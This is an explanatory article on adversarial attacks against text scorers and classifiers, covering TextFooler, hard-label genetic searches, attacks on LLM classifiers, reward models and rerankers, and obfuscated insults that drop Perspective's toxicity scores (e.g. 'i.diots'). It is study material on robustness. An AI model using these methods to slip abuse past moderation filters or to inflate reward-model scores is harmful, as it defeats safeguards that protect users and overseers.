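# Adversarial attacks on text models that output scores or probabilities

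## How attacking a score differs from attacking a label

Many language systems are scorers, models that take a text and return a number, either a probability between 0 and 1 or a score without bounds. A moderation filter returns the probability that a comment is toxic, an essay grader returns a mark, and a search engine scores each page's relevance to a query. A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots, scores the quality of an answer.

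An adversarial attack on a scorer is an attempt to move its score away from what the text deserves. The attacker might swap one word for a synonym, misspell an insult, or paste in an unrelated sentence. If the score changes and a human reader can see no good reason for the change, the altered text is an adversarial example. Most research on adversarial examples in text concerns classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and an attack on a classifier succeeds when the category changes. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (2022) observes that regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number, are less common in language processing and are attacked less often. The definitions used for classifiers need some changes before they apply to scorers.

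### From text to number to label

A toxicity filter typically computes an unbounded number, the logit, and then converts it into a probability. A model with a single logit z uses the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps a logit of 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88, and −2 to 0.12. A model with several classes computes a logit l_c for each class c and applies the softmax, which divides e^(l_c) by the sum of e^(l_i) over all the classes so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, the softmax probability of one class is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other class's logit.

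A classifier's label comes from a rule applied to its scores. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) writes a classifier as k(x) = argmax f_l(x), meaning that it computes a score for every class l and returns the class with the highest score. If there is only one output, the rule is a threshold, the score at which a system starts to treat a text differently, for example by hiding it. Every classifier of this kind therefore contains a scorer, but the label discards most of the information in the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, comments that score 0.51 and 0.99 are both labeled "toxic".

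Other scorers never produce a probability for a single text at all. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, build reward models and rerankers (models that re-sort a first list of search results) by taking a language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word, and putting in a new layer that outputs one unbounded score. A score of 7.2 from such a model means little by itself, because training only compares texts with one another. For a reward model, each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. Training raises the probability that the preferred answer A beats the rejected answer B:

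P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Scores of 7.2 and 5.2 give the first answer a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, of being preferred to the second, and so do scores of 102 and 100. The zero point is arbitrary because adding a constant to every score changes no comparison. The differences between scores determine the odds, so an attack that adds 3 to one answer's score multiplies its odds against any fixed rival by e^3, or about 20.

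The unit also varies from model to model. Tamber and colleagues also train dense retrievers, which score a passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. This similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and in training they divide it by 0.01 before the softmax. A gap of 0.02 between two passages therefore counts as much as a gap of 2 in the reward model.

### What counts as an error for a classifier

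*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, gives an example in which a sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" is replaced with "spotless", the same classifier rates the sentence as negative, with 100% confidence after rounding.

This is an adversarial example because the label changed when it should not have. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits this into separate conditions. A goal function is true when the model's output on the altered text meets the attacker's aim. Constraints are true when the altered text keeps some required property of the original. The paper sorts constraints into four families, which require the altered text to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters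 with the original, or arouse no suspicion in a reader. An attack must satisfy the goal function and every constraint the attacker has adopted.

The second condition stands in for a human judge. Balda and colleagues model that judge as an "oracle" classifier, whose label must stay the same while the attacked classifier's label changes. "Wrong" can mean different things here, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three definitions. Let f be the model, c the correct answer, x the original input and x′ the altered input. The model's prediction for x′ may differ from its prediction for x (f(x′) ≠ f(x)), from the correct answer for x′ (f(x′) ≠ c(x′)), or from the correct answer for x (f(x′) ≠ c(x)).

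For labels, the distinction usually doesn't matter. If the model's original label was correct and the edit doesn't change the correct label, all three conditions are equivalent. For example, a favourable review stays favourable when one word is replaced with a carefully chosen synonym. Exceptions exist, but they take some ingenuity to construct. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

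### What counts as an error for a scorer

Almost any edit to the input changes a scorer's real-valued output, if only in the sixth decimal place. If any change in the prediction counted as success, nearly every edit would be a successful attack. The definition of success therefore has to include a minimum size for the change.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, turns negative. "There is no natural margin in regression tasks," Balda and colleagues write. They conclude that an attack on regression can simply push the output as far as possible, whereas doing the same to a classifier might push the input away from the boundary and leave the label unchanged. This gives an attacker on regression a quantity to maximise, but no threshold for deciding when the attack has succeeded.

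In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) raise what I think is the deeper difficulty, which is that the correct answer changes too.

 A classifier should give the same answer after a small edit, but a regression model should often give a slightly different one. Their experiments use tables of figures such as house prices and malware risk scores, and for simplicity they assume that the attack leaves the true value alone. A footnote concedes that this is not strictly so. Ideally, they argue, a model should pay a penalty only where its output moves further than the true function does:

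|f(x) − f(x + Δ)| > |f\*(x) − f\*(x + Δ)|

Here Δ is the alteration and f\* is the true function. Because f\* is unknown, Nguyen and Raff use the training data to set the permitted change in output, which is the difference between a point's correct value and that of its nearest neighbour. This allowance matters in essay marking, for example, because a grader may be right to take off a tenth of a mark for a clumsy synonym even if the essay's meaning is intact.

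Researchers therefore have to define success, and one option is to require a minimum shift in the output. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) attacks models that predict a car's steering angle from a picture of the road. An attack succeeds if the altered image moves the prediction by at least θ but would not change how a human driver steers. Artificial fog shifted the predicted angle by nearly 1 radian on average, which is an error for any reasonable θ, but few text attacks produce such clear results.

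Work on explaining models uses the same device. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) replaces the classifier's margin with a tolerance δ and bounds upward and downward changes separately. Direction also matters for attacks, since a student wants a higher mark and someone posting an abusive comment wants a lower toxicity score.

An attack can also be counted as successful when the score crosses a threshold, which turns the score back into a label. This criterion suits a filter that acts at a fixed score, but it doesn't apply to a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary.

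For such models, Tamber and colleagues compare the altered text with another text. The attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage rises to first place, or if a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. This comparison avoids the question of units and tolerates small changes in the true score, provided the better text remains better. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a good text, they use a looser rule and count any rise in score as a success. They argue that this rule needs no margin because irrelevant material is unwanted by definition and should not earn a higher score.

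TextAttack's source code puts three rules in one goal function. If the user has set a maximum score, the attack succeeds when the correct class's score falls below it. If no maximum is set, the model returns a single number and the correct answer is a decimal number, the attack succeeds when the output is at least 0.5 from the correct answer. In all other cases, the label must change. The 0.5 threshold is questionable because it is half the range of a probability but very small for a reward that varies by tens of points. The code also measures distance from the correct answer rather than from the model's original output, so if the model was already off by 0.45, the attack only has to increase the error by 0.05.

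### One comment under several definitions

Suppose a toxicity filter gives an abusive comment a score of 0.92. Its author misspells a word, and the score falls to 0.61. The site hides every comment that scores 0.5 or above, so this one stays hidden. Human readers still consider the comment toxic, so its correct score is 1.

| Definition of success | Calculation | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Score crosses the threshold of 0.5 | 0.61 is above 0.5 | No |
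| Score falls below a chosen maximum of 0.7 | 0.61 is below 0.7 | Yes |
| Score shifts by at least 0.2 | 0.92 − 0.61 = 0.31 | Yes |
| Score shifts by at least 0.5 | 0.92 − 0.61 = 0.31 | No |
| Score lies at least 0.5 from the correct value | 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 | No |
| Comment drops below a milder one that scores 0.75 | 0.61 is below 0.75 | Yes |

Whether the attack succeeded depends on how the site uses the score. If the site only hides comments automatically, the author has gained nothing. If moderators work through a queue from the highest score down, the comment now sits behind a milder one and may stay unread for longer. If readers judged the misspelt insult to be slightly milder, by 0.07 for example, only the remaining 0.24 of the fall in score would be the filter's error.

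When there are more than two classes, one attack can also push the correct label's probability lower than another does and still fail to change the label. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives an example from image recognition. One altered picture kept its correct label although the probability of that label had fallen to 30.25%. Another lost its correct label at 34.74% because a different class had become more probable. Someone attacking the score would therefore prefer the first picture, even though its label didn't change.

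### Why searches often work on logits

The sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1, so an attacker's progress there is hard to see in the probability. Lowering a logit from 5 to 3 reduces the probability only from 0.993 to 0.953. Two more steps of the same size, to logits of 1 and −1, reduce it to 0.731 and then 0.269. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so the curve is about 38 times steeper at a logit of 0 than at a logit of 5.

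The logit for the abusive comment above fell from 2.44 to 0.45, also a drop of about 2. If an attack must shift the probability by at least 0.2 to count as a success, this one succeeds and the step from 5 to 3 fails, although the logit fell by about the same amount in both.

Attackers noticed early that the choice of scale matters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares seven formulas that an attack on an image classifier might minimise, some written in probabilities and some in logits. One of the logit formulas subtracts the logit of the attacker's target class from the highest logit among the other classes and replaces any negative result with zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends objectives of this type because logits vary mostly linearly, while the loss, the measure of error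 used in training, can vary exponentially and leave the search with almost no signal.

*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that when a system reports only a few decimals, the softmax is insensitive to increases in the largest logit. For example, a filter that prints three decimals shows 1.000 for a logit of either 8 or 10.

Logits are more useful than probabilities when the search follows gradients or weighs the size of a change against something else. For a filter with a single output, a search that only picks the lowest-scoring candidate makes the same choices on either scale, apart from rounding, because the sigmoid preserves order. The same threshold also means different things on the two scales. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* describes a goal on logits that by default treats a first logit below 0.5 as success. If a sigmoid follows,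 a logit of 0.5 is a probability of 0.62, so a comment with a logit just below 0.5 would meet the goal, but a filter with a probability threshold of 0.5 would still hide it.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that flattening a classifier's scores can make it look more robust without making it so. They divided a film-review classifier's logits by a very small constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This raised the average confidence from about 97% to 99.98% but changed no labels, so accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 88.96%. Under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, accuracy appeared to rise from 17.82% to 54.35%. This happened because the attack could no longer use the scores to identify which edits were helping, and most of the apparent gain vanished once the researchers rescaled the logits.

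*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes something similar as a deliberate defence. The defence multiplies the logits by a random positive number at each request, which preserves the label but makes the scores the attacker sees vary unpredictably. This is much less attractive for a scorer, whose users want the score itself. Multiplying by 0.5 would lower the abusive comment's original score of 0.92 to 0.77, and multiplying by 2 would raise it to 0.99.

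### The parts of an attack and the attacker's view

Morris and colleagues divide every attack in their library, TextAttack, into four parts. The goal function defines success and also supplies the number that the search is meant to increase. Constraints limit the allowed changes, for example through a grammar check or a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences. A transformation generates candidates, for instance by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus or letters with lookalikes. A search method determines which candidates to try and which to keep; the simplest kind changes the most influential words one at a time.

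This division makes it fairly easy to turn an attack on labels into an attack on scores, since in principle only the goal function has to change. The library's early contents still reflect the field's preference for attacking labels. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in 2020, 13 try to change a classification, and none targets a numerical score by default.

The constraints may also need attention. Requiring an attack to preserve grammar is harmless when the target is a sentiment classifier, but grammar is part of what an essay grader is supposed to mark. Many attacks also use a similarity model to check that the meaning has survived, which is circular because that model is itself a scorer. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* warns that if the similarity model is unreliable, the constraint may be worthless.

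The information available to an attacker limits which searches are possible. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients to calculate which changes should move the output most. For attackers without that access, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes two main cases. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's numerical outputs, either probabilities or logits. In a hard-label attack, which NIST calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the final category. *Learning to Attack* (2020) adds blind attacks, in which the attacker gets no feedback and which seldom perform well.

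A query is one request for the model's output on one text. In the example of the abusive comment, a score-based attacker sees the score fall from 0.92 to 0.61 over two queries and knows that the misspelling helped. A hard-label attacker sees "hidden" both times and learns very little.

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, give a rough measure of the difference. They report the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack meets its goal, which depends heavily on how strict the constraints are. A paraphrasing attack called MAYA succeeded on 71.3% of news items with only a classifier's labels and on 75.2% with its probabilities. The gain is modest, but MAYA uses the probabilities only to pick the best sentence from a set of ready-made paraphrases. Moraffah and Liu's own attack uses them to guide the writing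 of new paraphrases, and it succeeded on 81.2%.

Defenders can respond by lowering the threshold, but this raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged. They can also use adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers. However, the correct score for an altered text may be unknown. For most of their attacks, Tamber and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the model only when the altered text scores higher than the original, which requires no exact target.

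## A sentiment classifier with its probabilities shown or hidden

A sentiment classifier reads a film review and estimates the probability that it is positive. Some services show users this probability, and others show only the word "positive" or "negative". Researchers have attacked film-review classifiers under both conditions, so this task gives a fair idea of how much seeing the probability helps an attacker.

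Most of the experiments use the same two collections of reviews. IMDB contains full-length reviews, which average 215 words, and MR contains reviews of about 20 words. The target is usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers adapt it to a task by training it further on labelled examples.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters. It ranks the words of a review by how much the classifier depends on them, then replaces words with synonyms in that order until the label changes.

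To rank the words, the attacker deletes each one in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Let X be the review, Y its correct label, X∖w the review without the word w, and F_Y the probability that the classifier gives to Y. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another class Z, the rise in the probability of Z counts as well:

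I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two classes the rise equals the fall, so a word whose deletion changes the label gets double credit.

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.94 to "positive" for the invented review "A warm and funny film with a clumsy ending." The deletions might produce these numbers:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
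| funny | 0.46 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| warm | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| ending | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| clumsy | 0.98 | −0.04 |

TextFooler skips very common words such as "a", "and" and "with", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It therefore starts with "funny". Its candidate replacements are the 50 words nearest to "funny" in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, excluding any whose cosine similarity to "funny" is not above 0.7.

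Two filters then narrow the candidates. One removes words with a different part of speech, such as the noun "hilarity". The other uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to check that the sentence keeps roughly the same meaning. Suppose "peculiar" fails this test. The attacker sends the remaining versions to the classifier, which returns 0.90 for "amusing", 0.88 for "humorous" and 0.69 for "comical". None changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "comical", which lowered the probability most, and moves on to "warm".

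With "comical" in place, suppose that replacing "warm" with "cordial" gives 0.58, "toasty" 0.47 and "heated" 0.41. The last two change the label. Once a replacement changes the label, TextFooler picks the successful version closest in meaning to the original, say "toasty". The attack ends with "A toasty and comical film with a clumsy ending", which is odd but still favourable. It has used 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the synonyms.

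An attacker targeting the score would have preferred "heated" and might have continued to the next word. If the scorer has a single output and no classes, the first importance formula is enough.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries per review on average. On the short MR reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed and 166 queries per review. BERT was among the best models available when the paper appeared at a conference in 2020. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the attack as a baseline.

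Much of the attack's effect came from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%. The sentence-similarity filter weakened the attack and increased the number of queries it needed. Without the filter, accuracy on MR dropped to 6.2%, and the average number of queries on IMDB fell to 884. The paper's prose says the filter compares each candidate with the original review, but in the pseudocode it compares each candidate with the partly altered review, which would make the filter less strict by letting small losses of meaning accumulate.

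### Attacking with yes-or-no feedback

If the service hides its probabilities, the attacker loses most of this ranking. In the example, an attacker who sees only labels learns from the nine deletions that "funny" matters, but cannot distinguish the effect of "warm" from that of "film" or "clumsy". The classifier still labels the review "positive" with each of the three synonyms for "funny", so the attacker has no reason to prefer "comical". In a long review, deleting a single word may never change the label.

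Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, deal with this by starting from a text that is already misclassified. To get one, their attack replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. In the example this might produce "A heated and comical film with a graceless ending", which the classifier labels negative.

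The attack then tries restoring each original word separately and checks the label. Restoring "clumsy" leaves the review negative, but restoring "warm" or "funny" makes it positive again, so the attack restores only "clumsy". If several words can each be restored without bringing back the correct label, the attack starts with the one that makes the text most similar to the original and stops before the correct label returns.

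A genetic algorithm then keeps a population of altered reviews that the classifier still gets wrong, favouring those closest in meaning to the original. In each round it selects two parents, picking a text with similarity z with probability proportional to e^z. It builds new texts by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then mutates some of them by restoring an original word or, if that brings back the correct label, by looking for a closer synonym. In the example, a mutation could replace "heated" with "toasty" and produce the sentence that TextFooler found.

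The two attacks have exchanged objective and constraint. With X′ for the altered review, F(X′) for its label and ε for the minimum similarity, they are roughly:

TextFooler: minimise F_Y(X′) subject to Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

Hard-label attack: maximise Sim(X, X′) subject to F(X′) ≠ Y

The hard-label attacker can measure progress without the hidden probabilities, because computing the similarity between the original and altered text doesn't require contacting the service. The attacker queries the service only to check that the altered text is still misclassified. The same method would work against any scorer that reveals a yes-or-no result, such as whether a comment appears on a site or which of two answers a reward model prefers.

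Maheshwary and colleagues measured the effect of each stage when attacking BERT on IMDB. The random substitutions alone changed 20.1% of the words. Undoing the unnecessary ones reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search reduced it to 3.1%.

The hard-label attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1% on IMDB and 7.4% on MR, compared with 13.6% and 11.5% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words, 3.1% against 6.1% on IMDB and 10.7% against 16.7% on MR. This is surprising because the hard-label attack has less information, but the comparison is uneven. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, whereas the hard-label attack keeps improving its text. With a population of 30 and a limit of 100 rounds, it can generate nearly 3,000 new texts per review, not counting the synonyms tried in each mutation. The paper reports no query counts, and its averages leave out texts in which more than 25% of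 the words changed.

### Do real services show their scores?

One argument for hard-label attacks is that they are more realistic. Maheshwary and colleagues call the assumption that attackers can see confidence scores "not realistic". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, agree that most real services hide these scores.

Moraffah and Liu take the opposite view, describing class probabilities as the most common form of feedback in practice and naming Microsoft Azure and MetaMind as services that return them. Neither side supports its claim with a count of services, and whether an attacker sees probabilities probably depends on who the attacker is. A customer of a classification service may well receive them, but someone who posts a comment on a site that uses the same service sees only whether the comment appears. Developers testing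 their own models always have the scores, so they can still use attacks that need them to find weaknesses.

### How much the probabilities help

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on BERT with the same number of queries. They set the query budgets around the average number TextFooler needs, and counted the queries that the hard-label attacks use for random initialization toward those budgets.

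| Reviews | Queries allowed | TextFooler: success / words changed | Genetic search with labels only: success / words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% / 11.4% | 90.7% / 31.0% |
| MR | 150 | 73.2% / 14.9% | 94.6% / 24.1% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% / 3.1% | 87.3% / 22.9% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% / 5.4% | 93.3% / 18.8% |

With a budget of 50 queries, the hard-label attack succeeds more often than TextFooler, even though it sees only the predicted label and TextFooler sees the probabilities. On a 20-word review, TextFooler spends about 20 queries deleting words before it tries any synonyms, so it often runs out of queries before it succeeds. The hard-label attack changes many words at once and usually changes the predicted label quickly, but its genetic search then has too few queries left to bring the text back close to the original.

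The damage to the text is large enough to put the successes in doubt. Ten volunteers labelled short reviews that the genetic search had altered with a budget of 100 queries, and they chose the original label only 62.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If readers can no longer tell that a review was favourable, it is hardly an error for the classifier to change its label.

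Seeing the scores does not always help an attacker, even when the attacks being compared both use a genetic search. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared an earlier genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses the probabilities to decide which texts survive, with the hard-label version. Each had 2,000 queries per review. On MR, the success rates against BERT were almost identical, at 65.6% with scores and 65.8% with labels. On IMDB, the hard-label attack succeeded more often, at 77.0% against 50.9%, and both changed about 5% of the words. Part of the reason may be that the score-based search starts from the original review, while the hard-label search starts from a text that already has the wrong label.

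To isolate the value of feedback, an experiment has to keep the candidate texts fixed and vary only what the attacker sees. Moraffah and Liu come closest to doing this with their sentence-level attack. The attack uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) turns a sentence into a vector z and another (the decoder) turns vectors back into sentences. Adding a little random noise to z before decoding it produces a sentence with similar content but a different structure.

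The attack samples 20 noise vectors around a mean μ, decodes them into 20 sentences and asks the classifier for its probabilities. It then shifts μ towards the noise that worked best and repeats the process up to 50 times, for a maximum of 1,000 queries. The quantity that it lowers is

L = max{0, log F_Y(X′) − max log F_i(X′)} + λD(X, X′)

where the second maximum runs over the wrong classes i, D measures the difference in meaning and λ sets its weight. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the attacker recovers the margin on the logit scale from probabilities alone. With labels only, all 20 sentences might come back as "positive", and the attacker would have no idea where to move μ.

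On IMDB, sentences from this search space fooled BERT 40.1% of the time when the attacker used no feedback and 45.9% when labels showed which candidates had succeeded. Using the probabilities only to pick the best candidate raised success to 52.3%, and using them to steer the search raised it to 62.2%. The first three rates followed the same order in two other search spaces, where steering was impossible. It is unclear whether the 62.2% was measured with a penalty on differences in meaning. Moraffah and Liu say they removed the penalty for this comparison, but their main experiment, which included it, has the same result. Since the penalty lowers success, including it would, if anything, make the benefit of steering look smaller.

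That is fairly good evidence that probabilities help when the rest of the attack stays the same. But TextFooler is a stronger attack on film reviews. It fooled BERT on about 85% of the IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly, and its altered texts had an average similarity of 0.86 to the originals, compared with 0.65 for the rewritten sentences.

### Getting more from each query

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If one edit in a hundred changes the label, the average answer carries about 0.08 bits. Hard-label attackers therefore learn most when they query texts close to the decision boundary.

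TextHacker, an attack by Yu and colleagues, ranks words without probabilities by testing replacements in a text that has only just crossed the decision boundary. One replacement in such a text often brings the correct label back, whereas a single synonym seldom changes the label of an ordinary review. TextHacker keeps a table of weights for every position and synonym. If the label stays wrong after a replacement, the new word's weight rises by r and the old word's falls by 2r, so the position as a whole loses importance. If the correct label returns, the signs are reversed. With 2,000 queries, TextHacker succeeded on 73.1% of MR reviews and 81.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 65.8% and 77.0% for the genetic search.

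Liu and colleagues attribute the genetic search's many queries to the large set of candidates it maintains. Their attack improves a single text and relies more on similarity, which it can calculate without querying the classifier. For each changed word, it finds a synonym that keeps the label wrong, samples other words near that synonym, and calculates how each would affect the text's similarity to the original. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors from the first synonym to these words, which gives a direction in which similarity should increase. After that, the attacker needs queries only to find a synonym in that direction that keeps the label wrong.

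The attack by Guo and colleagues rejects many candidates before querying the classifier. It proposes a random synonym for one of the changed words and estimates how promising the candidate is as A × Q. A is higher for positions that have often appeared in earlier successes, and Q combines similarity, number of edits, grammar and fluency. The attack queries the classifier only if the candidate passes a partly random acceptance test based on this product. Its success rates are the same as the genetic search's because the two share a random opening, but its texts are much closer to the originals. With 400 queries on IMDB, it changed 4.2% of the words, compared with 22.9% for the genetic search and 3.1% for TextFooler, which succeeded less than half as often.

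Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, return to the original review as the starting point. They look for a small set of words S that holds the label in place. The attacker keeps S intact, masks other words at random and records how often the label survives:

p_S = share of masked versions that keep the original label

The attack adds words to a set S until p_S passes a threshold, using most of its samples on the sets that are hardest to tell apart. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" alone did not make the label stable enough, but adding "character" did. The attack then replaces the words in S with synonyms.

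With 100 queries per review, this attack fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR reviews, and the genetic search fooled it on 36.6%. Guo and colleagues report 93.6% for the same genetic search on the same dataset with the same query budget. The amount of editing probably explains most of the gap, since the average share of changed words was 5.3% in the first experiment and 27.2% in theirs. Success rates for hard-label attacks therefore mean little unless the share of changed words is also reported.

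The ranking also seems to help less when it comes from labels. When Liang and colleagues attacked an older type of network and chose words at random instead of by rank, success on MR fell only from 50.6% to 46.0%. Removing TextFooler's ranking had a far larger effect, although the victim models and budgets were different.

Running several attacks in sequence can succeed on more reviews than running one. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) builds sequences of three hard-label attacks from a pool of seven, which gives 210 possible sequences. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original review with the remaining queries. An evolutionary search tests sequences on BERT with 100 short reviews to find one that balances a high success rate with few edits. Strong attacks tend to succeed on the same reviews, so adding a weaker attack can help more than adding another strong one. The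 paper reports that its chosen sequence outperformed single attacks on other datasets and models. A developer who tests a classifier against only the strongest attack may therefore overestimate its robustness.

Attackers who can see scores have also found ways to use fewer queries. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far and uses it to choose the next text to try. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022), an attack of this type needed fewer queries than competing attacks on both MR and IMDB.

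### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify reviews without training for the task. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a setup in which the user supplies an instruction and a review, the model answers in words, and the user's software maps that answer to a label. The attacker often sees no probabilities, so *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) asks the model how confident it is and uses its answer instead.

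Hard-label attacks carry over to these classifiers with little change. With 50 queries per MR review, Guo and colleagues changed the label in 89.6% of cases for LLaMA 2 and 71.7% for GPT-4o mini. They also had to change more of the words for GPT-4o mini, 19.8% compared with 14.9%. Liang and colleagues, who limited edits more tightly, succeeded on 62.2% of MR reviews with Gemma 3 and 44.1% with a small version of Qwen2.5. Training the Qwen model on the task reduced its rate to 32.1%. These models date from 2023 to 2025 and most are small, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

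A language model may also give an answer that is not on the list. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, give the example of a model that has to choose from six emotions, including joy, and replies "happy". To solve this, they build their own classifier with a fixed set of labels. They have the victim model label 50 texts, turn each text and its label into a vector, and group the vectors into three clusters. They then train a small model to predict the cluster.

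The attacker can see this substitute's probabilities because it runs on their own computer. They find the cluster whose meaning is farthest from the review, delete each word of the review in turn, and rank the words by how much each deletion raises that cluster's probability. TextFooler ranks words in a similar way, but by how much the correct class's probability falls. The attacker replaces the top-ranked words with synonyms and only then queries the victim model.

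Adversarial examples do not automatically transfer between models. Two other IMDB classifiers still had accuracies of 84.1% and 85.1% on texts that TextFooler had built against BERT. Wang and colleagues tested their approach on film reviews with five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". A single attempt per review changed GPT-4o's answer in 32.0% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 50.8%. With five attempts, the rates rose to 56.1% and 80.7%. The attack by Liu and colleagues reached 36.3% on GPT-4o with about seven queries.

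The query counts appear to omit the 50 requests used to label the first texts, a fixed overhead that matters less as the number of targets grows. A bigger problem is that any change of label counts as success, so moving a review from "positive" to "very positive" counts as much as moving it to "very negative". The five ordered labels are a coarse score, and the size and direction of the shift would be more informative.

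Other classifiers can return several labels at once, and the number varies from text to text. For these, Wang and colleagues measure the share of the original labels that disappears, averaged over all texts:

success = 1 − average of (original labels that remain / original labels)

An attack that removes "joy" and "love" from a text labelled "joy", "surprise" and "love" scores two thirds. On the film reviews, one attempt per text removed between 29.3% and 46.1% of the labels, depending on the model. The measure counts partial progress, as an attack on a score would, but it ignores labels that the attack adds. If the model keeps all three labels and adds "anger", the attack scores zero.

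## Toxicity and injury filters

To evade a filter, an attacker only has to move the text's score across the filter's threshold. A defender can respond by changing the model, the threshold or both.

The best-known target is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score the toxicity of online comments. Most of its attackers were outsiders who could only send it text. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked a filter it had built itself to keep injuries out of stories. Redwood could retrain the filter after each attack and choose its threshold.

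### Disguised insults and negated insults

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity model, gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that other people would probably stop taking part in the conversation, and it trained the model on comments rated by panels of ten people. A public website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score immediately, which is the only access a score-based attack needs.

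In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) used Perspective's website to test altered versions of nine insulting sentences that it offered as examples. In one version of each sentence, they disguised the insults by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting dots or spaces. In another, they left the insults intact and added "not".

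| Sentence | Original | Insults disguised | Insults negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" | 90% | 15% ("i.diots", "un.educated") | 83% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% ("st.upid", "ig.norant") | 84% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |

Over all nine sentences, the average score fell from 85% to 14% with the disguises and to 76% with the negations.

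These are opposite errors. The score for "i.diots" fell sharply even though a reader still sees the insult, while adding "not" hardly changed the score even though it changes the meaning. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, call the first method obfuscation, which produces false negatives, and the second a polarity attack, which produces false positives. Only obfuscation helps someone who wants to post abuse, because a polarity attack leads the filter to hide a comment that isn't abusive.

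The difference also affects what counts as an error. Nguyen and Raff's rule penalises a model when its output changes more than the correct answer does. This covers the disguised insults, but it would miss the negation errors, where the output changes too little.

According to Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, the early model used bag-of-words features, which record the words in a text but largely ignore their order. This probably explains both errors, since such a model treats "i.diots" as a different word from "idiots" but still detects "idiots" in "not idiots".

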